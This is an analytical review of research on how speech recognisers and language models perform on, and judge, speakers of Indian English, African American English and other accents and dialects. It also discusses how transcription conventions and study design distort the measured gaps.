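India's National Programme on Technology Enhanced Learning (NPTEL) publishes free video courses by professors at the country's leading technical institutes. In *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates*, Rai, Jaiswal and Mukherjee (2023) tested YouTube's captions and a small version of Whisper on 9,860 of these lectures. The recordings totalled 8,740 hours but came from only 332 lecturers. The table gives the median error rate for each group.

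| Group of lectures | YouTube, median WER (%) | Whisper Base, median WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturers from north India | 13.6 | 10.8 |
| East India | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| West India | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| South India | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| Women | 13.6 | 9.6 |
| Men | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Reserved castes | 13.8 | 11.4 |
| Unreserved castes | 14.6 | 11.9 |

Both systems did best for lecturers from the north and worst for those from the south, but the difference was less than 2 percentage points. The subject made a larger difference, with Whisper's average error rate at 18 per cent for computer science and 10 per cent for nanotechnology. If lecturers from different regions tended to teach different subjects, technical vocabulary rather than accent could explain some of the regional gap.

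Women had lower error rates than men, but only about 18 of the lecturers were women. The researchers counted each lecture as a separate case in their statistical tests, although the average lecturer gave about 30. Thirty lectures by one woman provide little evidence about other women's voices, so the tests overstate how certain the differences are.

The caste comparison is even weaker. India reserves university places and government jobs for groups that have historically faced discrimination, and Rai and colleagues used software to guess from each lecturer's name whether they belonged to such a group. The software was right for 40 of the 50 lecturers they checked by hand. Guessing that every lecturer was outside these groups might have done almost as well, because about three-quarters of the lecturers were. The researchers concluded that caste made no real difference, but with labels this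 unreliable they could have missed one. Professors at elite institutes may also sound more alike than people of different castes do in the wider population.

YouTube's captions had more errors for slow lectures (15.3 per cent) than for fast ones (13.9), mainly because they contained more words that weren't in the human transcript. Rai and colleagues suggest that recognisers handle fast speech better because native speakers talk faster. The way they measured speed might also explain the gap. They divided the number of words in the human transcript by the length of the lecture, so if the transcriber left out some of the lecturer's words, the lecture would look slower, and YouTube's correct captions for those words would count as errors.

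Whisper's published figures for speaking rate cannot be right. The medians are 9.3, 7.8 and 7.4 per cent for slow, average and fast lectures, but 11.8 per cent for all lectures. The median for the whole set must lie between the lowest and highest medians of its groups.

### Newer recognisers

The recognisers in both studies date from 2023 or earlier, but newer systems have not closed the gap. In the AppTek calls from 2026, even the most accurate system made about twice as many errors for Indian speakers as for General US speakers, and Whisper Large v3 sometimes got stuck in loops on Indian-accented recordings.

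These results may not hold where errors are most serious, such as in medicine. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025), a study of speech recognition in Indian healthcare, notes that earlier tests of Indian English used lectures or general conversation. Doctors and patients interrupt each other, name drugs and switch between English and other languages. One medical dataset includes Indian accents and drug names, but its 3,900 recordings are short and do not capture such conversations.

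### Guessing a word from a conversation

Language models can have trouble with Indian English even when they receive a correct transcript. *MD3* (2023) collects conversations between pairs of people in India, Nigeria and the United States. Some pairs played a game like Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain related words and the other guesses it.

Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi (2024), in *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding*, gave three models transcripts of these word-guessing games with the answer hidden. They used only games in which the human player had guessed correctly. The models first had to name the word unaided, then choose it from a list of all the words in the collection. The test had 311 American and 160 Indian conversations.

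| Model | Without a list, US (%) | Without a list, Indian (%) | With a list, US (%) | With a list, Indian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.8 | 45.6 | 78.8 | 72.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.7 | 34.4 | 50.8 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5 | 43.8 | 67.5 | 56.9 |

The models were 17 to 22 percentage points less accurate on Indian conversations than on American ones when they had to produce the answer themselves, and 3 to 11 points less accurate when they could choose it from a list. They had therefore often understood enough of the Indian conversations to recognise the answer but not to produce it. Further training on 52 Indian conversations raised Llama 3's accuracy with the list to 74.4 per cent, almost level with the 74.6 per cent it reached on American conversations after training on those. Without the list, a gap of 11 points remained.

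The Indian games were probably harder for reasons other than dialect. Many of the words were Western names and references that were more familiar to the American players. Indian pairs took an average of 6.8 turns to reach the answer, and American pairs took 4.1. A longer, less direct description could confuse a model in any variety of English.

### Language or cultural knowledge?

Srirag and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the Indian conversations without dialect features, to separate the effect of dialect from that of the clues. If dialect were the main problem, accuracy should have risen close to the American level. Without a list, it rose by only 0.2 points for GPT-4, 2 for Llama 3 and 5 for GPT-3.5. But the rewritten conversations were about a quarter shorter, so GPT-4 may have removed useful clues along with the dialect. The researchers also dropped some conversations from the test because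 GPT-4 had summarised them instead of rewriting them.

They also used software to add Indian English grammar to the American conversations without changing the words to guess or the cultural references. Accuracy without a list fell by 8 points for GPT-4, 7 for Llama 3 and 13 for GPT-3.5. These drops suggest that grammar accounts for about a third of GPT-4's gap and perhaps two-thirds of GPT-3.5's. The estimates are rough because adding grammar by rule can produce sentences that no Indian would say, and the software failed on some conversations.

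Some of the other errors occur because the players relied on shared knowledge. In one game the word was "Adele". An Indian player described breakfast foods until the partner thought of "idli", a steamed rice cake, and then used that word to lead the partner to the singer's name. To follow the clue, a model has to know what an idli is and notice that "idli" and "Adele" sound similar.

Srirag and colleagues examined 30 Indian and 30 American conversations that GPT-4 got wrong, and linked 5 of the Indian errors and 6 of the American ones to shared cultural knowledge. The larger difference was in how players gave clues. In 16 of the Indian errors but only 3 of the American ones, a player split a name into parts, such as "Billie" and "Holiday", and described each separately. Players may have done this because they did not know who Billie Holiday was. If so, the unfamiliar Western name made the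 game harder for the Indian players, and their roundabout clues made it harder for the model.

Tests of whether a model can recognise Indian English face the same difficulty. A mention of rupees identifies a conversation as Indian whatever its grammar, so Oh and colleagues point out that a correct label doesn't prove the model knows the dialect. On a filtered set of real conversations, further training raised the share of Indian ones that Qwen3-8B identified correctly from 44 to 90 per cent. Its initial score therefore reflected a gap in training more than a limit on what a model of that size could learn.

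### Sentiment and sarcasm

Srirag, Joshi and colleagues tested nine models, including Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, on Google reviews and Reddit comments from Australia, India and Britain. Annotators labelled each text as positive or negative, and the Reddit comments also as sarcastic or not. The researchers trained the models on labelled examples from the variety they were tested on. The table gives the average F-score for each variety.

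| Task | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment of Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Sarcasm in Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The models did worst on Indian English in all three tasks, even after training on Indian examples. The gap was largest for the reviews and smallest for sarcasm, where British and Indian English scores differed by only 0.02. Sarcasm is difficult for people too, and in every variety, pairs of annotators agreed on it less often than on sentiment.

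Indian Reddit comments averaged 27 words, compared with 38 for British and 52 for Australian comments, so the models had less text to judge from. Only 13 per cent of the Indian comments were sarcastic, against 42 per cent of the Australian ones, which gave the models fewer examples of sarcasm to learn from. Some Indian comments also mixed English with other languages. The differences in score therefore reflect length and subject as well as dialect.

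An analysis of Mistral's mistakes gives some evidence that dialect is a cause. In 90 Indian texts that Mistral misjudged, the researchers counted 97 non-standard features of grammar or vocabulary, compared with 9 in 70 Australian texts and 7 in 53 British ones. They also counted 33 local expressions in the Indian texts, but only 3 cases where a reader would have needed more context. They did not count these features in texts that Mistral judged correctly. If the features were just as common there, dialect might not have caused the mistakes.

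### Slang

In one test of slang, small models did better on Indian English than on Australian English. *Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) tested seven models, with at most about 8 billion parameters, on 64 Indian and 313 Australian expressions. The models had to fill in the expression missing from example sentences. When they could write anything, they supplied the exact expression 3 per cent of the time for Indian English and 2 per cent for Australian English.

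Those figures are a poor measure of understanding, because a model that writes "move up" where the original had the Indian word "prepone" has still understood the sentence. A multiple-choice version of the task is a better measure. The models picked the right expression from four options 54 per cent of the time for Indian English and 44 per cent for Australian English, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Qwen3-4B, the strongest model, scored 80 and 59 per cent respectively on sentences that another model had written for the test.

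Dilsiz and colleagues suggest that Indian expressions may be better represented in training data than Australian ones. The difference could also come from which expressions were tested. "Prepone" has been in use since at least the 1950s and appears in ordinary office emails, so it is probably easier than "a kangaroo loose in the top paddock", an Australian phrase for someone not very bright. One annotator chose the expressions for each country, and a different choice could change the ranking. Still, the study shows that a variety's status does not reliably predict how well models know its vocabulary, since most Australians speak English as a first language.

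### Spoken questions in an Indian accent

Speech language models have to handle a speaker's accent and answer the question at the same time. To test both, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026, *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*) used Google's speech generator to turn 400 multiple-choice exam questions into speech in American, British and Indian accents, with one male and one female voice. They played each question with the answers in the original order and in reverse.

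Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 80.1 per cent of questions correctly when they were asked in an American accent, 79.4 per cent in a British accent and 79.5 per cent in an Indian accent, averaged over the voices and answer orders. The difference between the American and Indian accents is about two questions in 400. Reversing the order of the answers lowered accuracy by up to 4.5 points, so answer order affected accuracy more than accent did.

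The voices may have been too easy to understand to reveal a gap. When the researchers checked the English clips with two recognisers, at least one of them transcribed 91 per cent without error. Even the best system had error rates of 10 per cent or more on real Indian speakers in the AppTek calls. The clips also used the wording of the original exam questions, so they tested pronunciation but not Indian vocabulary or grammar. Wei and colleagues repeated the test with voices cloned from three real people, one for each accent, and found much the same pattern, but three people cannot represent the range of accents in India.

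A model can also have the same average accuracy across accents but answer individual questions differently. Wei and colleagues measured how consistently nine models answered the same question in different accents, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Most scores were between 0.4 and 0.8. A speaker with an Indian accent would therefore get about as many correct answers as an American, but not always to the same questions. Models that transcribed the speech and then answered from the transcript were more consistent, probably because the transcript removed most of the accent.

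### What users report

Benchmarks measure tasks that researchers choose, which may not be the tasks that cause users trouble. Holt, Held and Yang (2024), in *Perceptions of Language Technology Failures from South Asian English Speakers*, asked 78 speakers of South Asian English and a control group of American English speakers about their experiences with language technology. The South Asian group was more likely to recall failures and to mention specific problems with technology for written language.

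The emphasis on writing is useful because some research treats Indian English mainly as an accent. A co-author of BESSTIE writes in an article for the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, that models often reply in American English to people who write in another variety, including Indian English. This may frustrate users, for example when someone writes "prepone" and gets a correct answer that says "reschedule to an earlier time" instead.

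A survey of what people remember cannot show how often the software failed. Someone who expects a voice assistant to misunderstand an Indian accent may remember its mistakes better. Holt and colleagues used the complaints to build two tests, one of South Asian vocabulary and one of Indian English grammar, and ran 11 families of language models on them. Testing the two separately makes it easier to tell whether a model's errors come from the vocabulary or the grammar.

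## Do models judge people by how they speak?

In most tests, language models rate people less favourably when they write in African American English than when they express the same content in mainstream US English, even if nobody mentions race. The evidence on spoken accents is newer and less consistent. Both kinds of test measure whether models misjudge people, not whether they misunderstand them.

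### Tests on human listeners

Psychologists devised the matched-guise test to reveal attitudes that people don't admit to or don't know they have. In Montreal around 1960, Wallace Lambert and colleagues recorded bilingual speakers reading the same passage in English and in French. Listeners, who believed that each voice belonged to a different person, rated the voices on traits such as intelligence. Since the speakers and the content were the same in both languages, any consistent difference in the ratings had to come from the language.

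Researchers later used the method with AAE. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people heard a Black speaker give an alibi. Listeners judged the speaker more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in AAE.

Landlords also react to how callers sound. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American anti-discrimination group, had white and minority callers phone landlords to ask for viewings, and landlords refused the minority callers far more often, according to *Linguistic Profiling across International Geopolitical Landscapes*. In other telephone tests, callers who sounded Black or Mexican American had less success in mostly white areas than in mostly Black or Mexican American ones. The linguist John Baugh named this practice linguistic profiling.

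### Comparing probabilities

Hofmann and colleagues adapted the test to language models. They put a tweet into an unfinished sentence such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave to each possible next word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". They used 2,019 tweets in AAE and a translation of each into standard English. For example, "cus they be feelin too real" was translated as "because they feel too real".

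For each adjective x, they averaged the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities over all n pairs:

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [ P(x | AAE tweet) / P(x | standard tweet) ]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.02 after the AAE tweet and 0.01 after the translation, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. Equal probabilities give a logarithm of 0. A positive average means that the model associates the word more with AAE than with standard English, and a negative average means the opposite.

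The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that began in 1933, in which Americans chose from a list the five words that best described an ethnic group. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to AAE, and among the five that people chose most often for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The models' associations agreed most with the 1933 study and less with each later one.

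Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. This comparison is looser than the one between dialects, because people in the Princeton studies described African Americans as a group, while the models described the writers of particular tweets. The people's lists included positive words such as "musical" and "religious", but people who saw only the tweets might have been just as harsh as the models.

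Informality could also explain some of the effect, because many speakers of mainstream US English also write "cus" in tweets. The translations also don't match the tweets' meaning exactly. Yang scored how similar in meaning tweets and translations from the same collection were, using a text-embedding model, which turns texts into numbers to compare their meanings. The average score was 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts and more than 0.98 for sentences that software had converted into a dialect by rule.

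Hofmann and colleagues ran several checks, and the results make it unlikely that informality explains the whole effect. Texts with random errors and texts in Appalachian English did not produce the same pattern. The researchers also tested eight features of African American English separately, including the habitual "be", "ain't" and a missing "is" or "are". Each feature evoked the stereotypes, although the strength varied a good deal, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

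### Jobs and criminal trials

The researchers used the same method to match speakers with occupations. On average, the models rated job words roughly 4 or 5 per cent less probable after AAE texts than after standard ones. The jobs least associated with AAE, such as professor, psychologist and economist, require a university degree. Those most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard, along with singer, musician and comedian. Jobs that the models linked more strongly to AAE tended to have lower prestige in an American survey, but the strength of this link explained only about 19 per cent of the variation in prestige.

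Some of these associations may reflect the actual distribution of jobs in the United States. They would still be harmful in hiring, because an employer who used them to choose among applicants would be penalizing individuals for past inequality. Associations with words such as "lazy" are different, because no employment statistics could support them.

In two further experiments, the models had to decide the outcome of a trial based only on a tweet presented as the defendant's statement.

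| Decision | AAE (%) | Standard English (%) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 68.7 | 62.1 | 11% |
| Death rather than life sentence for murder | 27.7 | 22.8 | 21% |

To calculate these percentages, Hofmann and colleagues first measured the probability the model gave to "convicted" and "acquitted" without any statement, then counted whichever outcome gained more when the tweet was added. A "conviction" therefore means that the tweet moved the model towards that word, perhaps only slightly, and not that a chatbot would announce a conviction. The experiment shows that dialect alone can shift a model's choice when the prompt contains no relevant evidence. The effect might be smaller with real evidence in the prompt.

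The figures also combine the paired tweets with a second, unpaired set, in which the AAE and standard texts had different meanings. The unpaired set is closer to real life, where job applicants write different things, but topic as well as dialect can affect its results. Hofmann and colleagues report broadly similar results for both sets.

### Why less overt prejudice did not mean less covert prejudice

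Developers train chatbots with human feedback. People compare possible answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. To test whether this removes prejudice, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained this way, with GPT-3.5, which was. They measured overt stereotypes by naming Black and white people in the prompt, and covert ones by using the tweets. The table shows how favourable the five most strongly associated adjectives were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

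| Stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt (the prompt names the race) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert (the prompt contains only the dialect) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes became much more positive, while the small change in the covert ones was not statistically significant. GPT-4 showed the same contrast: it gave only positive words for African Americans when the prompt named them, but only negative words for speakers of African American English.

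Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers remove only the racism they recognise. Filters discard openly racist text before training, and human raters reject openly racist answers. But few people notice prejudice about grammar, and the common collections of human feedback contain no examples that teach a model to treat African American English and standard English alike. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly. It compared only one pair of models, so any other difference in how OpenAI trained them could have contributed to the results.

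Yang's later work on reward models suggests that feedback training can introduce dialect preferences of its own. A reward model learns from human preferences to score answers, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores. Yang found that reward models scored isolated words found only in AAE higher than isolated words found only in standard English. In full passages of reasoning, they often scored AAE lower, by an amount that depended on the task and the model, so testing only single words would have been misleading.

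Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English and showed less overt prejudice against its speakers, but their covert stereotypes were stronger.

### Newer models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the current generation, on 24,024 pairs of job applications each and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between older and newer models. The test used paired résumés rather than dialect, so it can't show whether covert prejudice about AAE has also changed.

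*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The test uses these ratings directly, so it does not depend on small differences in word probabilities.

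When the models saw one tweet at a time, all three gave the standard versions higher scores for positive traits and lower scores for negative ones. Most of the differences were small to medium as measured by Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between the two versions divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The value of d ranged from about 0.59 to 0.69 for how articulate a tweet was and was below 0.2 for determination.

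The gaps grew when the models saw both versions side by side. DeepSeek-V3's average d rose by 52 per cent, and it showed a large effect on every trait except determination. The other two models' gaps also grew on most traits, but the gaps were smaller in other versions of Llama. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants is asking it to compare them, so a test that presents one text at a time could miss part of the bias. However, real applicants don't submit two versions of the same message, and seeing both together may have led the models to rate the wording, since nothing else differed.

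Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which tweet was in AAE. This increased the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini in side-by-side comparisons, but reduced them for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 when the models saw one tweet at a time. Kondapally and colleagues present the increase as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding that overt prejudice was weaker than covert prejudice, but the two studies measured different things, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race and gave no text. Both results can be true if a model avoids insulting Black people as a group but still rates a particular text in AAE lower.

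Some of the traits are also fairer to rate than others. A casual tweet may well be less "sophisticated" than a tidied-up translation, whatever the dialect. That doesn't justify rating the tweet's content as less intelligent, because the translation was meant to keep the content the same.

### Race or prestige?

AAE is associated with a racial group and has low prestige, so comparing it only with standard American English cannot show which of the two drives a model's judgment. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, computer scientists at Dalhousie University in Canada, designed a study to separate the two effects. It won a best paper award at the AIES conference on AI ethics in October 2026. They discuss the study with Smith (2026) in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, and Dalhousie News describes it in *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026).

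Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 sets of sentences in standard American English, AAE, standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. They had ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, assess the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. They measured how strongly each model linked the writer to positive words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" and negative ones such as "shady" and "unstable". Each role involves a closer relationship than the last, so they could check whether bias grows with closeness.

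Comparing the two Nigerian varieties helps separate the effects of race and prestige, because most speakers of each are Black but standard Nigerian English has much more prestige than Pidgin. If models reacted mainly to race, they should judge both varieties harshly, whereas if they reacted mainly to prestige, they should judge Pidgin more harshly. However, educated Nigerian and American writing can look almost the same, so a model might treat them alike only because it failed to distinguish them.

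Abdullah and Orji found that models associate the varieties with different stereotypes. The study produced more than half a million scores, but these come from 260 sets of sentences and ten models, so there are far fewer independent cases than scores.

Abdullah told Smith that the bias lies in the probabilities a model assigns to words rather than in the text it finally writes, so ordinary tests of a chatbot's answers won't catch it. How much this matters depends on how a landlord uses the model. A small shift in the probability of "reliable" can change the order of tenants if software ranks them by that probability, but it may not change a written recommendation unless two words were nearly tied.

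Prejudice against a dialect doesn't require a racial difference. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested models on regional German, which more than 40 per cent of Germany's population speaks. Kondapally and colleagues report that the models attached more negative associations to some dialects than to standard German. Hofmann and colleagues' results for Appalachian English show that a model can be biased against regional speech in general and also reproduce specifically racial stereotypes about AAE.

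### ChatGPT's replies

Bias can affect users directly through the answers they get, as well as people whom a third party is assessing. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 messages by native speakers of ten varieties of English, including standard American and British English, and had native speakers evaluate the replies. The models defaulted to standard varieties in their replies. Replies to the other eight varieties had more problems, including stereotyping and signs that the model had not understood the message.

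Having people judge a model's replies to messages is closer to ordinary use than forcing the model to choose between adjectives, but it is less controlled. The messages were not translations of one another, and speakers of different varieties judged the replies, so some groups may have been stricter than others. A condescending reply could also come from either bias against the writer or misunderstanding the request, which makes the two failures hard to separate here.

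### Judging a voice

Speech language models take audio as input, so accent can affect their answers even if they transcribe every word correctly. To study the advice that speakers receive, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, cloned the voices of one man and one woman for each of six accents. They used these voices to ask 40 questions, with and without hesitations, and collected 2,880 replies from three models, LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated the replies without being given the speaker's accent, and 18 people picked the most and least helpful reply from sets of four.

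Gemini's ratings showed no significant effect of accent overall. When Gemini compared replies in pairs, however, replies to Eastern European voices lost significantly more often than they won (192 losses and 142 wins, excluding ties). The human raters' choices differed more clearly by accent. The table shows the estimated chance that they would prefer the reply to each accent out of all six, which would be about 17 per cent each with no bias. It also shows two models' word error rates when transcribing the questions.

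| Accent of the voice | Chance of being preferred (%) | Qwen3-Omni, WER (%) | LFM2-Audio, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 25 | 8.0 | 116.2 |
| Mainstream US | 20 | 6.2 | 33.2 |
| Latin American | 16 | 7.3 | 43.1 |
| Southern British | 15 | 8.4 | 15.1 |
| Chinese | 13 | 7.1 | 32.2 |
| Eastern European | 11 | 5.8 | 57.4 |

Replies to the Eastern European and Chinese voices did significantly worse than replies to the US voices, while replies to the Indian voices did best. The models were not ruder to anyone. When Gemini compared replies for respectfulness, 88 per cent of the pairs were ties. The weaker replies were mostly vague and about half as long as the better ones.

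Qwen3-Omni and OmniVinci transcribed all six accents about equally well, so differences in their replies are more likely to come from misjudging speakers than from mishearing them. Mishearing could explain part of the gap for LFM2-Audio. Its replies were most helpful for southern British voices, where its transcription error rate was lowest, and least helpful for Eastern European voices, where its error rate was second highest. However, its error rates are unreliable because it sometimes answered a question instead of transcribing it. Qwen3-Omni, the best model, produced only 4 of the 879 low-rated replies, and the two weaker systems produced the rest.

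With only two voices per accent, a hoarse or badly cloned voice could look like an accent effect. Eastern European women received the least helpful replies, at 3.15 on a five-point scale against 3.62 for southern British women, but each group was a single cloned voice. The models also named the correct accent only 19 per cent of the time, barely above the 17 per cent expected from guessing, and answered "mainstream US" in 95 per cent of cases. A model could still respond to features of an accent that it can't label. In Yang's tests on text, a simple classifier could tell from the internal states of nine small models whether a question was in AAE or standard English more than 99 per cent of the time, although the models hadn't been asked to identify the dialect.

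*VIBE* (2026) tests models on open-ended tasks using recordings of real people. Accent made the most difference when models gave advice and the least when they reviewed a job candidate. The pattern held in a second collection of recordings, with more varied sentences and speakers who had different first languages. The models that were most biased in the first collection also tended to be the most biased in the second. The second collection has only 24 speakers, but agreement between two sets of real voices is still better evidence than a single set of cloned voices.

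The most tightly controlled study of voices examined gender rather than accent. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui et al., 2026) used recordings of men and women with the same accent and of similar age saying the same words. Eight audio models chose which of two terms, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", fitted the speaker. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the odds of choosing the stereotypically male job were about 1.9 times as high for a male voice as for a female one. When the model read the same words as text with a name attached, the odds were about 1.3 times as high for a man's name as for a woman's. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias.

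Among eight models, those that identified a speaker's gender more accurately also chose stereotypical terms more often. If accent works the same way, the weak accent recognition that Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues found may be limiting accent bias, and models could become more biased as they learn to recognise accents. Nobody has shown this for accent, and the eight models differed in many other ways that might explain the gender result.

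### Comparison with human interviewers

A model's bias matters less to an applicant if a human interviewer would have been just as biased. *A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 effects from studies with 7,596 participants in total. Interviewees with standard accents were rated 0.46 standard deviations higher than those with non-standard accents. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average interviewee with a standard accent would score higher than about 68 per cent of those with non-standard accents. The bias was stronger against women, as it was in the replies to Eastern European voices, and was greatest where interviewers stereotyped speakers with non-standard accents as less competent.

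Comparing that figure with the 0.59 to 0.69 for AAE tweets doesn't show that models are worse than people. Kondapally and colleagues divided by the spread of the differences within pairs, not the spread of the ratings, so the two results are on different scales. Their models also rated single tweets, while the interviewers assessed people answering questions. A fair comparison would give interviewers and models the same recordings and instructions.

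A model and a group of interviewers with the same average bias would affect applicants differently. Interviewers vary, so an applicant marked down by one may do better with another. If many employers use the same model, an applicant may meet the same bias each time.

### When is it legitimate to score delivery?

An examiner of spoken English has to assess pronunciation, and an employer hiring a telephone adviser has reason to care whether callers will understand the adviser. In such cases it is reasonable to score how easily the intended listeners can follow the speaker, which is different from scoring how close the speaker's accent is to a prestige accent. Glaswegian callers may find a Glaswegian adviser easier to follow than a newsreader from London, but a model that learned what counts as "clear" speech from its training data could score the newsreader higher.

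Maindidze and colleagues' results suggest that human interviewers judge more than intelligibility. In their meta-analysis of 41 effects, the penalty for a non-standard accent did not differ significantly with how easy the speaker was to understand or how much speaking the job involved. If interviewers were mainly judging how well a person would communicate at work, both should have mattered. An analysis of this size could miss moderate differences, so the results cast doubt on claims that accent scores reflect the needs of a job but don't disprove them.

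When a job doesn't depend on how someone speaks, the simplest safeguard is to withhold the applicant's voice from the model. *The Model Hears You*, by He, Qi and colleagues, proposes applying the principle of least privilege to audio models. This principle, from computer security, is to give a system only the access it needs for its task. Software that checks whether an applicant has a driving licence needs only the words of the answer.

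Scoring a transcript instead of a recording doesn't remove every clue to a speaker's dialect. "She happy" is still African American English in writing, and all of Hofmann and colleagues' results came from text. The score also depends on a speech recogniser that makes more errors for some accents, so an applicant could avoid a prejudiced rating of their voice but still get a poor score for words they never said. Employers would need to check the transcripts as well as the scores.

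Users may also object to a system drawing conclusions from their voices, even if its scores are accurate. In a survey of 1,000 Americans by Holtermann and colleagues, 44 per cent said they would avoid a voice assistant that inferred attributes such as gender or ethnicity to shape its replies. Strong concern was more common among people who had never used a chatbot (43 per cent) than among daily users (8 per cent).

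## How are the gaps measured, and what can distort the figures?

Researchers measure a gap by running the same software on speech or text from two groups and comparing the scores. The result depends on whose transcript counts as correct, how alike the recordings are, how many people took part and the formula used to compare the groups. Any of these can create or hide a gap of a few points. Gaps of ten points or more that recur with different speakers and methods are much harder to attribute to these factors.

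### Which transcript counts as correct?

People write down the same speech differently, so a recogniser's error rate depends on who wrote the reference transcript. Suppose a speaker of AAE says "um, she happy, she happy about it". One transcriber keeps every word, and another tidies the sentence to "she's happy about it". The table shows how two recognisers would score against each transcript.

| Recogniser's output | WER against the full transcript (%) | WER against the tidied transcript (%) |
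|---|---|---|
| um she happy she happy about it | 0 | 100 |
| she's happy about it | 57 | 0 |

The second recogniser changed the speaker's grammar, but nobody who scored it against the tidied transcript would notice.

*Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four human transcripts of the same ten hours of CORAAL interviews. Linguists who knew AAE wrote one, and the transcription companies Rev and Amberscript supplied the other three. When the researchers scored the transcripts against one another, treating one of each pair as a recogniser's output, the error rates ranged from 10 to 20 per cent. The error rates of Whisper and Rev's own recogniser could also shift by about 5 percentage points depending on which human transcript they were scored against.

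Fillers, repetitions and false starts accounted for more of the differences than anything else the researchers tested, and AAE grammar came second. Rev's style guide told transcribers to follow English grammar conventions while "maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", which leaves it unclear whether to transcribe "she happy" as spoken or add "is". Spelling causes a similar problem. CORAAL's transcripts keep AAE grammar but use standard spelling for pronunciation, as Mojarad and Tang explain, so a recogniser that writes "tes" when a speaker drops the final t in "test" is scored as making an error.

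A reference transcript with standardised grammar favours recognisers that also standardise grammar over those that don't. A reference can also favour the product of the company that made it. Rev's recogniser was trained on the work of Rev's transcribers, and its transcripts and theirs were the most similar pair in the comparison.

Heuser and colleagues had no recordings of white speakers, so they could not tell whether the choice of transcript changes the gap between groups. Choi, Teleki and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Single Ground Truth* (2026), but with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Transcribers produced three versions of about nine hours of interviews: a verbatim one, a clean one without hesitations, and a legal one that kept hedges such as "I think" but corrected slips. The table gives the error rates of one Rev recogniser designed to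 write down every word, for people without aphasia and people with the non-fluent kind.

| Reference transcript | No aphasia, WER (%) | Non-fluent aphasia, WER (%) | Absolute gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 4.0 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 4.4 |
| Legal | 5.7 | 19.6 | 13.9 | 3.4 |
| Clean | 8.8 | 30.4 | 21.7 | 3.5 |

Scoring against the clean transcript widens the absolute gap by 8 points, because every hesitation the recogniser writes down counts as an error and people with aphasia hesitate more. Choi and colleagues emphasise this increase, but the ratio of error rates is largest with the verbatim transcript.

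Choi and colleagues propose reporting the lowest and highest error rates across all legitimate conventions. For this recogniser, the range over all speakers is 9.8 to 17.4 per cent. Choi and colleagues also cite Heuser and colleagues as showing that transcription style drives the disparities for AAE speakers, but a study without a comparison group cannot show this.

Applying the proposal to AAE would mean deciding whether a transcript that turns "she happy" into "she's happy" is legitimate. Choi and colleagues accept any convention that professionals use for a real purpose, but add that a convention can be dominant in institutions without being authoritative for speakers who had no say in it. If the range of error rates included scores against standardised transcripts, a recogniser that erased AAE grammar could still have a low error rate at one end of the range. Publishing the error rate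 for each convention separately would avoid this.

### Recordings that differ in more than the speaker

Ideally, the groups being compared would talk about the same topics and use the same recording equipment. Koenecke and colleagues took their Black and white speakers from separate collections of interviews, so topics and equipment may have differed even though they matched the speakers by age and gender.

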